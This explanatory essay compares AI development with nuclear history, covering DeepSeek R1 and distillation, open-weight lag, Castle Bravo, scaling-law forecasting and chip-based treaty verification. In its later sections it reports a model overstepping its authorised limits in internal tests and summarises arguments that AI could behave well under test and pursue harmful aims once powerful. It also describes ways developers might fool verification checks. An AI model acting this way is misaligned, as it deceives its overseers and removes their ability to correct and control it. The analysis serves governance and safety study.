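It is uncertain how closely R1 matched o1. By the companies' own figures, R1 scored higher than o1 on AIME (79.8% to 74.4%) and lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions (71.5% to 77.3%). *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses an independent benchmark called WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds it did not fully catch up.

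DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Finding the recipe probably cost much more than following it once, because experiments take most of an AI company's compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as much for o1, but it considers many claims about how cheap R1 was to be overstated.

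The most serious dispute is over copying. In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told its paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Sun found this denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure it was true, but said other laboratories' replications suggest that DeepSeek's training method works well enough without such examples.

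DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check. The paper concedes that some web pages used in pre-training contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly. It also says the base model had seen a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened reasoning patterns that the base model had partly learned from solutions written by people and, in some cases, by OpenAI's models. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, credits DeepSeek with having "basically showed its hand" but thinks it is too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside its models.

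The replications make it likely that a capable laboratory could have started from o1's announcement and built something like R1 without copying o1's reasoning, but they don't show whether DeepSeek copied it.

### Why weights have no nuclear counterpart

Soviet spies brought home a description of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who copies the weights of an AI model gets the result of the most expensive step in building it. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 builds on, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a portable drive. The owner still has the weights after they are copied and may not notice the theft, whereas stolen plutonium would be missing from the inventory. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, 10.9 million times.

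Running a model still takes chips, and serving millions of users takes far more than running a single copy. A country with few chips could therefore use stolen weights for a limited number of tasks, but could not match the owner's output. This limit weakens as smaller models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

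Anyone with a copy of the weights can also change the model. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further training can undermine a public model's safety protections. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses this control once the weights are public.

The weights don't contain instructions for building the next model, though. Someone with only a copy of the weights can run the model, adapt it and train other models on its outputs, but falls behind again when the owner trains a successor.

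### Distillation

A company can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights by collecting the model's answers to many questions and training its own model on them. People now call this distillation, though strictly the term means training on the probabilities that the original model assigned to every possible output, which most outsiders cannot see.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models by the Chinese company Alibaba. The distillation used about 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek-V3's pre-training had used 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many. The table gives the results Epoch AI collected, and its figures for model size count only the weights active for each token.

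| Model | Size | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger copies kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest lost more than half of it on both tests. Alibaba had already pre-trained the Qwen models, so the 4 billion tokens were used only to add reasoning to an existing model.

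The overall saving in compute from distillation is harder to estimate. On one mathematics test, the distilled models needed at least hundreds of times less pre-training compute, but on GPQA they needed only several times less. Epoch AI finds such a large difference suspicious. Distilled models may do well mainly on the kind of question they trained on. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, for instance, often do worse when a task needs a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. A follower would probably still have to do its own reinforcement learning for its models to reason well in many settings.

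In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude. MiniMax allegedly conducted at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could have yielded 100 billion tokens if they averaged 10,000 each. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model in post-training. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, but the quantities are plausible, since far less data was enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning.

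Outsiders have also tried to trace copying through the words and phrases that each model overuses. One analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this analysis. A model can pick up another's phrases from ordinary web pages, and there are also rumours that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

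A company can limit distillation by hiding its model's reasoning, watching for customers who send millions of systematic questions, or keeping its best model from the public. All of these make the model less useful to honest customers. Customers pay for a model's outputs, so no developer can sell access and keep the outputs secret.

### How far open-weight models trail

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones reflects the combined effect of rediscovery, distillation and independent work. Epoch AI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both measure this delay by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model.

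| Published by | What the tests covered | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability (ECI) | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability (ECI) | about 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber attacks | 6 to 7 months |

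Open models may lag by more than four months in general capability. The average gap in May 2026 was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private tests may overstate the gap if testers use the open models through outside companies that run them badly.

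The lag has shortened since GPT-4, which open-weight developers took more than a year to match, but it is unclear whether it is still shrinking. AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 10 months for earlier models, so by its tests open models have been catching up, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly. All these estimates use models that outsiders can test. If the leading companies are holding back stronger ones, open models are further behind the best models than the estimates show.

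The lag also depends on which developers publish their weights. Baidu, a Chinese company that had favoured closed models, released an open one after R1 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Meta argued for open weights in 2024, but when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, it at first offered the model only as a service. If a few of the strongest open developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow, even though knowledge of how to build the models had spread just as far.

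A model can be several months behind the best models and still be dangerous. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, to be significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the best closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare.

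### Guarding weights and secrets

Closed weights are worth stealing because having them would remove this lag immediately. The published comparisons provide little evidence of how secure the weights are, since a government that stole a model and used it quietly would not submit it to a benchmark. The accusations against Chinese companies concern model outputs, which any customer can collect, so better protection of the weights would not have prevented what the companies are accused of doing.

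*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that the motives of AI spies will differ somewhat from those of the atomic spies, most of whom acted from political conviction. AI spies could be motivated by nationalism or by the belief, common among AI scientists, that software should be open to all. Money may matter more than it did in the 1940s, because private companies do most AI work and the penalties for stealing from them are lighter than those for betraying military secrets.

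Chip controls make secret methods for saving compute more valuable, because a country with few chips has to save compute wherever it can. Stealing these methods could help it get around the shortage, just as the stolen implosion design helped the Soviet Union get around its shortage of good uranium. If governments restrict the chip trade further, countries will also have more reason to steal the engineering secrets behind chips and the machines that make them.

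The essay also gives a safety argument for preventing theft, which applies even to people who do not care which laboratory wins. In one model of technological races, a developer with a large lead can do more to make its work safe, and spying shrinks the lead and adds to the hostility between rivals. But strict security can drive away conscientious scientists, and it makes AI systems harder for outsiders to examine. Willison, a programmer who builds on models like o1, objected to its hidden reasoning because hiding it from competitors, who might have trained on it, also kept him from seeing how the model had handled his requests.

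## How well designers can predict what they build

AI developers may not know how a system will behave, whether they invented its training method or copied it. Bomb designers had the narrower problem of predicting whether a device would explode, how powerfully, and with what effect on its surroundings. They could use physics to calculate much of this before they built anything.

### What bomb designers could calculate

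In July 1941, four years before Hiroshima, the British report that Washington filed away predicted that a uranium bomb would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons. Ord considers the estimate close enough for planning. The Americans used several times as much uranium-235 as the British had thought necessary, so the estimate was very close per kilogram of uranium. The report's cost estimates were much less accurate. The American enrichment plants cost more than 40 times the report's estimate, and running them cost about 70 times its estimate for each bomb.

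The uranium bomb's design was simple enough that the Americans trusted their calculations and dropped it without first testing one. They did test the plutonium bomb, because implosion was much harder to calculate. Later designs still surprised their makers, including two from Livermore that failed when tested in 1953.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test, the bomb's designers had to predict correctly whether it would ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. In the summer of 1942, while Oppenheimer's group was studying fusion, Edward Teller noticed that a bomb would create unprecedented heat on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea fuse. If each burning region released enough energy to ignite the next, the reaction would spread around the planet. A single test by either the Americans or the Germans could then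 kill everyone.

Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced everyone, including Teller, that the fire could not spread and had seemed able to only because of Teller's very cautious assumptions.

Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller set out a fuller version in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a secret report that Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy, which heats the surrounding air, with the rate at which hot electrons radiate energy away. Most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

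Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed that the nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch. They also left out several effects that would have reduced the energy available. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and it became uncomfortably small at around 100 billion degrees. According to their summary, quoted in Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than any then planned, with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, could heat enough air to that temperature.

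"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" a fusion reaction to spread through the atmosphere. But it called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It could not entirely rule out a more complicated way of burning, and it warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

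By then the United States had already exploded several bombs. Ord credits the scientists of 1942 with taking the danger seriously but criticises the conditions in which they checked it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work, which could have biased them. He suggests that the project could have appointed one team to argue against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently.

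Teller's record shows why a second team would have been useful. In the same year as the ignition report, he chaired the conference that wrongly judged the classical Super feasible. Both questions depended on whether burning nuclei would release energy faster than it escaped. Teller wanted the Super to work, and he relied on incomplete calculations. In the ignition report, he and his colleagues exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure and still found that the atmosphere would not ignite. Their caution is a better reason to trust that finding than the fact that the world survived, because nobody would have been alive to report an ignition.

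### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was the first shot of the Castle series and is still the most powerful American nuclear test. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected 6 megatons and got 15, two and a half times as much. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons, and Ord's account gives it as 5.

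Ord attributes the error to the lithium in the fusion fuel. The designers assumed that one of its isotopes, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than lithium-6, the isotope they were counting on. Brookings also blames the lithium fuel, while the National Security Archive notes that the exact reason remains classified. In April another bomb in the series, Koon, fizzled, so within a few weeks the designers had greatly underestimated one bomb's yield and greatly overestimated another's.

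They had considered a result about this large possible. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cites a message of 18 February 1954 that gave an upper limit as high as 15 megatons. Los Alamos had calculated this limit at the request of the scientists running the test, who used maximum yields when planning how to protect people and the most probable yields when planning how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, allowed for an even larger yield when he decided how far away aircraft should stay. The history comes from the institutions responsible for the test, but it cites records from before the explosion.

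The mistake about the fallout did more harm. Radioactive debris reached inhabited atolls within hours, and officials evacuated 236 islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 island residents who received excessive doses. The debris also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield. A later Castle shot of about 7 megatons produced a cloud of similar height and width, and every Castle test at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap, one of the evacuated atolls. Apart from the error in yield, the forecasters misunderstood what a bomb of that size would do to its surroundings, paying too little attention to debris that would fall from the top of the cloud.

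Ord thinks Bravo casts doubt on the ignition calculation. In his view, a calculation that humanity's survival depends on should have less than a 1% chance of a major error. The same laboratory later made such an error on a somewhat similar problem, after more work and with better knowledge. The warning of 18 February weakens the comparison a little, since 15 megatons was within the stated range. The two calculations also treated doubtful reactions differently. The Bravo designers assumed that one would add nothing, whereas the ignition report assumed that such reactions would happen as often as possible.

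### Forecasting a model's average error

AI developers can also predict one quantity well before they build a large model. They call it the loss, and it is the model's average error in predicting text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common scaling law for it. In simpler letters it is

loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Developers train a series of small models, find the values of E, A, B, a and b that best fit the results, and use them to estimate the loss of a larger model.

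Training compute is proportional to N times D, so a developer can also use the formula to estimate how far extra compute can reduce the loss. If a and b are both 0.3 and the developer splits compute optimally between a larger model and more data, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above E. The next tenfold increase removes about 29% of what is left. Each equal reduction in loss therefore takes more compute than the last, but the developer can estimate how much in advance.

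These forecasts have also been wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude, but they concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than training data. Developers who followed this advice trained their models on too little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate.

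Lourie and colleagues think many later failures came from careless choices of training settings, such as how much the program adjusts the weights at each step. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They still caution that extending the curve magnifies small errors, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 2,500 times as many weights as their largest model.

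### Predicting particular abilities

Developers cannot tell from a low loss what a model will be able to do. The scaling hypothesis, that larger networks will eventually produce AI that transforms society, goes well beyond what these formulas predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict scores on specific tasks from the loss and found that the scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and performance on some tasks gets worse before it gets better. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment's setup could completely alter the trend.

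*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a forecaster that is more flexible than conventional curves, a neural network that learns from the records of earlier models how scores tend to develop. On 66 tasks, its average error in predicting accuracy was 1.99%, against 3.56% for the curves. But it predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones, so its forecasts partly depend on data from when an ability is already developing. An average over many tasks can also hide large errors on the few where performance changes abruptly, and those tasks may matter most for safety.

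Models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities when they reach equal loss, even if they differ in size or design. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about one model from another with the same loss, but someone has to build that other model first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, adds that abilities generally emerge at similar stages when researchers repeat a training run from different random starting points, although some runs differ substantially.

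### The jump in explosive power

If some abilities appear suddenly, AI as a whole might also become far more powerful in one step, as explosives did. Grace (2015) examines this idea in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times.

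Grace points out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often mean a different jump, the one that happens when a pile of fissile material reaches critical mass. Little happens as engineers add material until that point, and then the chain reaction runs much faster than people can respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared this to an AI system becoming good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each improvement speeding up the next.

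Explosives improved so much in the 1940s because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between in nature. The pile's behaviour does not explain the jump, since older, chemical explosives also used chain reactions. Grace finds "no obvious analog in AI" for that gap in energy. She concludes that the bomb's sudden arrival is no reason to expect AI to arrive suddenly, though this leaves open whether AI could improve itself in a chain reaction.

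She wrote before the transformer existed, but later evidence mostly supports her view of the first kind of jump. Loss has fallen smoothly as compute has increased over a very wide range. Some abilities have improved abruptly, as mathematics did with OpenAI's o1, but these improvements are much smaller than the one nuclear energy brought to explosives.

How sudden a change looks also depends on what one measures. Ord, drawing on Grace's research, notes that the atomic bomb was an enormous leap in explosive power per kilogram but not per dollar. Even excluding development costs, one more Nagasaki-type bomb probably cost more than TNT with the same explosive power. Similarly, in AI, average error can fall gradually while a particular skill goes from useless to useful within a single generation of models.

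### Predicting misbehaviour from training data

Developers also need to know how a model will use its abilities. Training a model further on data with one narrow flaw, such as bad advice on a single subject, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Developers usually discover it by auditing the finished model.

In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tested whether forecasters could predict a model's misbehaviour before it was trained further. They trained 17 models further on 32 datasets and looked for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattering a user who has a bad plan. Forecasters saw the data and a description of the model, and estimated the chance that each kind would increase significantly.

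The main score is the probability that a forecaster ranks a case where the misbehaviour increased above one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Chen and colleagues simply asked some leading AI models for a forecast. The best of these scored 0.65, and others scored close to 0.5. Models that predicted their own behaviour did worse than chance.

A purpose-built forecaster scored 0.80. It uses an AI model to read the training dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A statistical formula then combines these ratings with how common each problem is in general and how often the model being trained showed it before the extra training. The test used five models stronger than any used to fit the formula, because developers would most want forecasts for stronger models. On a balanced set of cases, the forecaster was correct about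 70% of the time.

That is useful, but a developer would need much more to skip the audit. Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not show how a model acts in a real conversation. When they removed suspicious examples from an ordinary training dataset, most of the models gave better answers to the questions, but it was unclear whether the models also behaved better in open-ended conversations. The study covers only additional training on small datasets, so it provides little evidence about the aims a model might acquire in pre-training or long reinforcement learning.

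### The argument that AI is grown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this weakness comes from the method itself, because developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers write and understand the program that adjusts the billions of weights, but they do not choose what the weights end up doing, and mostly cannot work it out by reading them afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares are at MIRI, which has also drafted a treaty to restrict AI development.

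Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system may acquire aims that match its developers' only under training conditions. Training strengthens whatever internal processes produce good scores, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food helped their ancestors survive. People then invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without serving that purpose. If an AI much more capable than people pursued aims that had diverged in this way, they argue, it would destroy humanity, leaving no chance to try again.

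The contrast with Bravo supports the first part of the argument. When the bomb exploded more powerfully than predicted, physicists had a short list of nuclear reactions to check and could measure the one they had neglected. A developer whose model lies has no comparable list, and usually trains the model again and tests whether it lies less.

The later steps of the argument are less secure. A system's aims might differ from the intended ones only slightly, or in ways people could tolerate or correct. In the sweetener example, the drive missed its purpose without destroying the people who have it. To conclude that imperfect aims lead to extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need further claims about how capable the system becomes and how little warning people get.

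Researchers are also becoming less dependent on a model's outward behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes cases in which the mechanism behind an ability forms inside a model before the ability shows up in tests, so monitoring the mechanism can give an earlier warning. The review also describes statistical methods for estimating how often a model will do something rare and harmful, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Both approaches can make a trained system more predictable even though nobody designed its details, but only if researchers know which mechanism or behaviour to look for.

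### Danger in development

If developers cannot predict an AI system's aims, they take a risk as soon as they build it. In a 2011 paper on AI arms races, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong consider this a critical difference from nuclear weapons, whose main danger lies in deployment and use. A stored bomb does nothing until somebody detonates it or an accident sets it off, but an advanced AI system might cause a catastrophe while its developers are still working on it.

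Atmospheric ignition is the closest nuclear parallel, because there too development alone would have caused the disaster. Shulman and Armstrong observe that the formal report of 1946 came too late to protect anyone, since the first explosions had already happened. The episode is also little evidence of whether governments would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global risk, because the calculations made the risk look extremely small and nobody had to make that choice.

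They expect such a danger in AI because resources and protection against attack are useful for almost any goal. A system with harmful aims might therefore behave well while it is weak and under test, and act on those aims only once it has more power. They think developers with plenty of time could probably avoid this by abandoning risky approaches. But in a race, the winner would keep most of the benefits while all of humanity shared the risk of disaster. The most optimistic or careless competitor would be likely to take the lead.

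Shulman and Armstrong had no advanced systems to study, and they assumed that AI would at some point greatly accelerate its own development. Without that acceleration, a developer would have more time to notice a system misbehaving. But the point about safety tests requires only that a system can tell a test from real use, or behaves differently in the two for some other reason.

### Whether testing can replace prediction

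Bomb designers could not predict everything either, so they tested. Kunkle and Ristvet describe the Bravo test as an experiment to gather basic data for later weapons. AI developers can test far more often and more cheaply, and can correct a model between tests. On this view, imperfect prediction is normal in engineering, and developers should improve a system in small steps and check the results.

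Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects were large but came slowly as people and organisations learned to use them. They argue that a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They treat deception by AI systems, which developers already test for, as an engineering problem. They think safety depends heavily on how people use a model and what they allow it to do, so it doesn't require a guarantee that the model itself will behave well.

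The main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is over whether failures in small tasks give enough warning of failures in large ones. A bomb behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, so a full-scale test is good evidence of what an identical bomb will do. If an AI system behaves differently under test, more testing of the same kind may make its developers more confident without showing them how it will behave in use.

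*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simple mathematical model in which developers correct every failure they detect. Measured alignment can stay at 100% while true alignment falls, because undetected failures accumulate. An audit that finds some of these failures improves the estimate of alignment, but that estimate can still be too high. The model's figures are illustrative, and it shows only that this could happen. True alignment falls in every version of the model because the paper assumes that the failures nobody ever detects grow the most.

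Events in 2026 gave each side some support. In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, this is how testing should work, because OpenAI found the problem before release. But OpenAI had already trained a very capable system that overstepped its limits, presumably without intending or foreseeing this. Slow public adoption offers no protection from what a model does inside the company that builds it. The tests are unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge from a news report how serious the failures were.

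The best evidence for step-by-step correction came in August 2026, when Chen Yueh-Han and other researchers reported that automated AI researchers had reduced ten target alignment failures. If such systems can do this work reliably, developers could correct many more faults than human researchers have time for. But they would first need a way to measure each fault, and improvements measured in testing may be smaller in use. Success with ten chosen failures also doesn't show how well the approach would handle one that nobody had thought to measure.

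## Nuclear-style controls on materials and facilities, applied to AI

If developers cannot be sure what a new AI system will do, governments may want some control over who builds one. Horowitz and Kahn note that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, have both pointed to the IAEA as a model. The agency checks civilian nuclear material under a system called safeguards. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied safeguards and their counterparts in other treaties. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with rules on training large AI models would mostly pose problems that nuclear inspectors had already managed. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

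### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must report its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites. Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because specific claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration.

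Each facility then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. It records what enters and leaves each area, and inspectors compare the books with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Measurements of powders and liquids are never perfect, so the result is rarely zero, and the agency needs a rule for how much missing material matters. It uses the "significant quantity", its estimate of what a state needs for one weapon. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, which a state would still have to enrich. Baker reports that critics consider the figures too high.

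Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they can discover missing material before the state could finish a bomb. They count containers, weigh them, check them with radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, they use cameras and tamper-evident seals to monitor stored material. A state could take a lot from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors make quick checks on many containers and precise measurements on a random sample. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

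If the figures don't add up, the agency asks the state for an explanation, measures again or requests extra access. To refer a serious case to the UN Security Council, the agency only has to show that it cannot verify the state's declaration, not that the state is building a bomb. In practice it usually waits for fairly clear evidence. Member governments then decide what to do, since the treaty sets no penalties.

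### Declaring and counting AI chips

Declarations would carry over to AI fairly easily, with states listing their AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Governments and companies might consider these locations sensitive, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

Chips should in one way be easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so records should match the inventory exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because rogue data centres would be hard to detect. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site. As a last resort, governments could stop production.

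Chips sold before any agreement are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, therefore have no known owner, and a government that left some of them out of its first declaration might not be caught.

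If every new chip went to a registered site, the hidden chips would eventually age and fail. But better algorithms would let the ones still working train more capable models each year, so it is unclear whether the danger from this gap would shrink.

### A significant quantity of computing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), proposes something close to a significant quantity for chips. Under its draft treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

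Sixteen H100s running at their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic would need about a year to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and in practice at least twice as long. At the rated speed, they could reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in under four days. The 16-chip limit would therefore make a banned run very slow for anyone with a single small cluster, but it would not stop people from training smaller models without permission.

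The significant quantity of plutonium is based on physics and has been used for decades. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI system needs, and Scher and colleagues say they chose low thresholds for that reason. The right threshold would also keep falling. If the compute needed for a given capability drops threefold a year, a threshold of 16 chips today would have to fall to about five next year and fewer than two the year after.

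Lower limits also require inspectors to sample many more chips. Suppose a state declares *N* chips but has replaced *m* of them with dummies. If inspectors open *n* at random, the chance that they miss every dummy is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵐ. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to open at a site with 100,000 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy.

| Chips replaced with dummies | Chips inspectors must open |
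|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 230 |
| 100 | about 2,300 |
| 16 | about 13,400 |

Inspectors could check compliance with a limit of a thousand chips in an afternoon or two, but for a limit of 16 they would have to open more than an eighth of the equipment at the site. They could avoid most of this work if chips could reliably prove their identity electronically.

### Checking what the chips are doing

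Nuclear practice helps least with checking what a chip is being used for. Inspectors can learn what they need to know about a can of plutonium by confirming that it is full and sealed, but a chip in its proper place looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard, and finds no comparable way to detect harmful AI before it does harm.

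Technical researchers have tried to narrow the problem to one that measurement can solve. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how an inspector could confirm which model, data and code a developer used without stealing any of them. In one of their proposals, which resembles nuclear material accounting, the developer declares its training runs, and a small, secure computer that both sides trust repeats selected parts to check that they give the declared results. Meters on the power supply indicate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared runs account for only part of that total, the site also did computing it didn't declare.

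A developer could try to defeat this with data designed to pass the repeat test, or by padding its declared work with pointless calculations. Baker and colleagues therefore want several largely independent checks. Chips could keep secure records of their own activity, and devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declared work. Inspectors could also rely on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. These methods could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work if staff stayed loyal. The technical methods would probably be easy to evade until researchers solve a long list of problems. The study is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, and it covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months.

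*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A nuclear inspector who returns after three months can still weigh the plutonium, but a data centre could complete a training run and delete the records in that time. Occasional visits would therefore be of little use without monitoring equipment that runs between them.

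Companies would also worry that inspectors might copy their models. Nuclear powers had a similar fear. Under the 2010 New START treaty, soft covers over the warheads let Russian and American inspectors count them without seeing their design. Baker considers an equivalent for AI essential, and in 2023 he listed it among the things researchers still had to develop.

As a last resort, a government can switch off a data centre, and inspectors can easily confirm that it is off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this when they judge that known sites are controllable even in the worst case. Their judgement is purely technical. A government would find it very hard to keep a large site off for long, because the same chips serve enormous numbers of customers.

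At best, all these methods show that a developer followed a technical rule. Baker and colleagues warn that whether the rule reduces the danger must be worked out separately. Limits on uranium work because uranium's behavior is well understood, but even a perfectly verified limit on training could still permit a model that nobody understands.

### Finding what nobody declared

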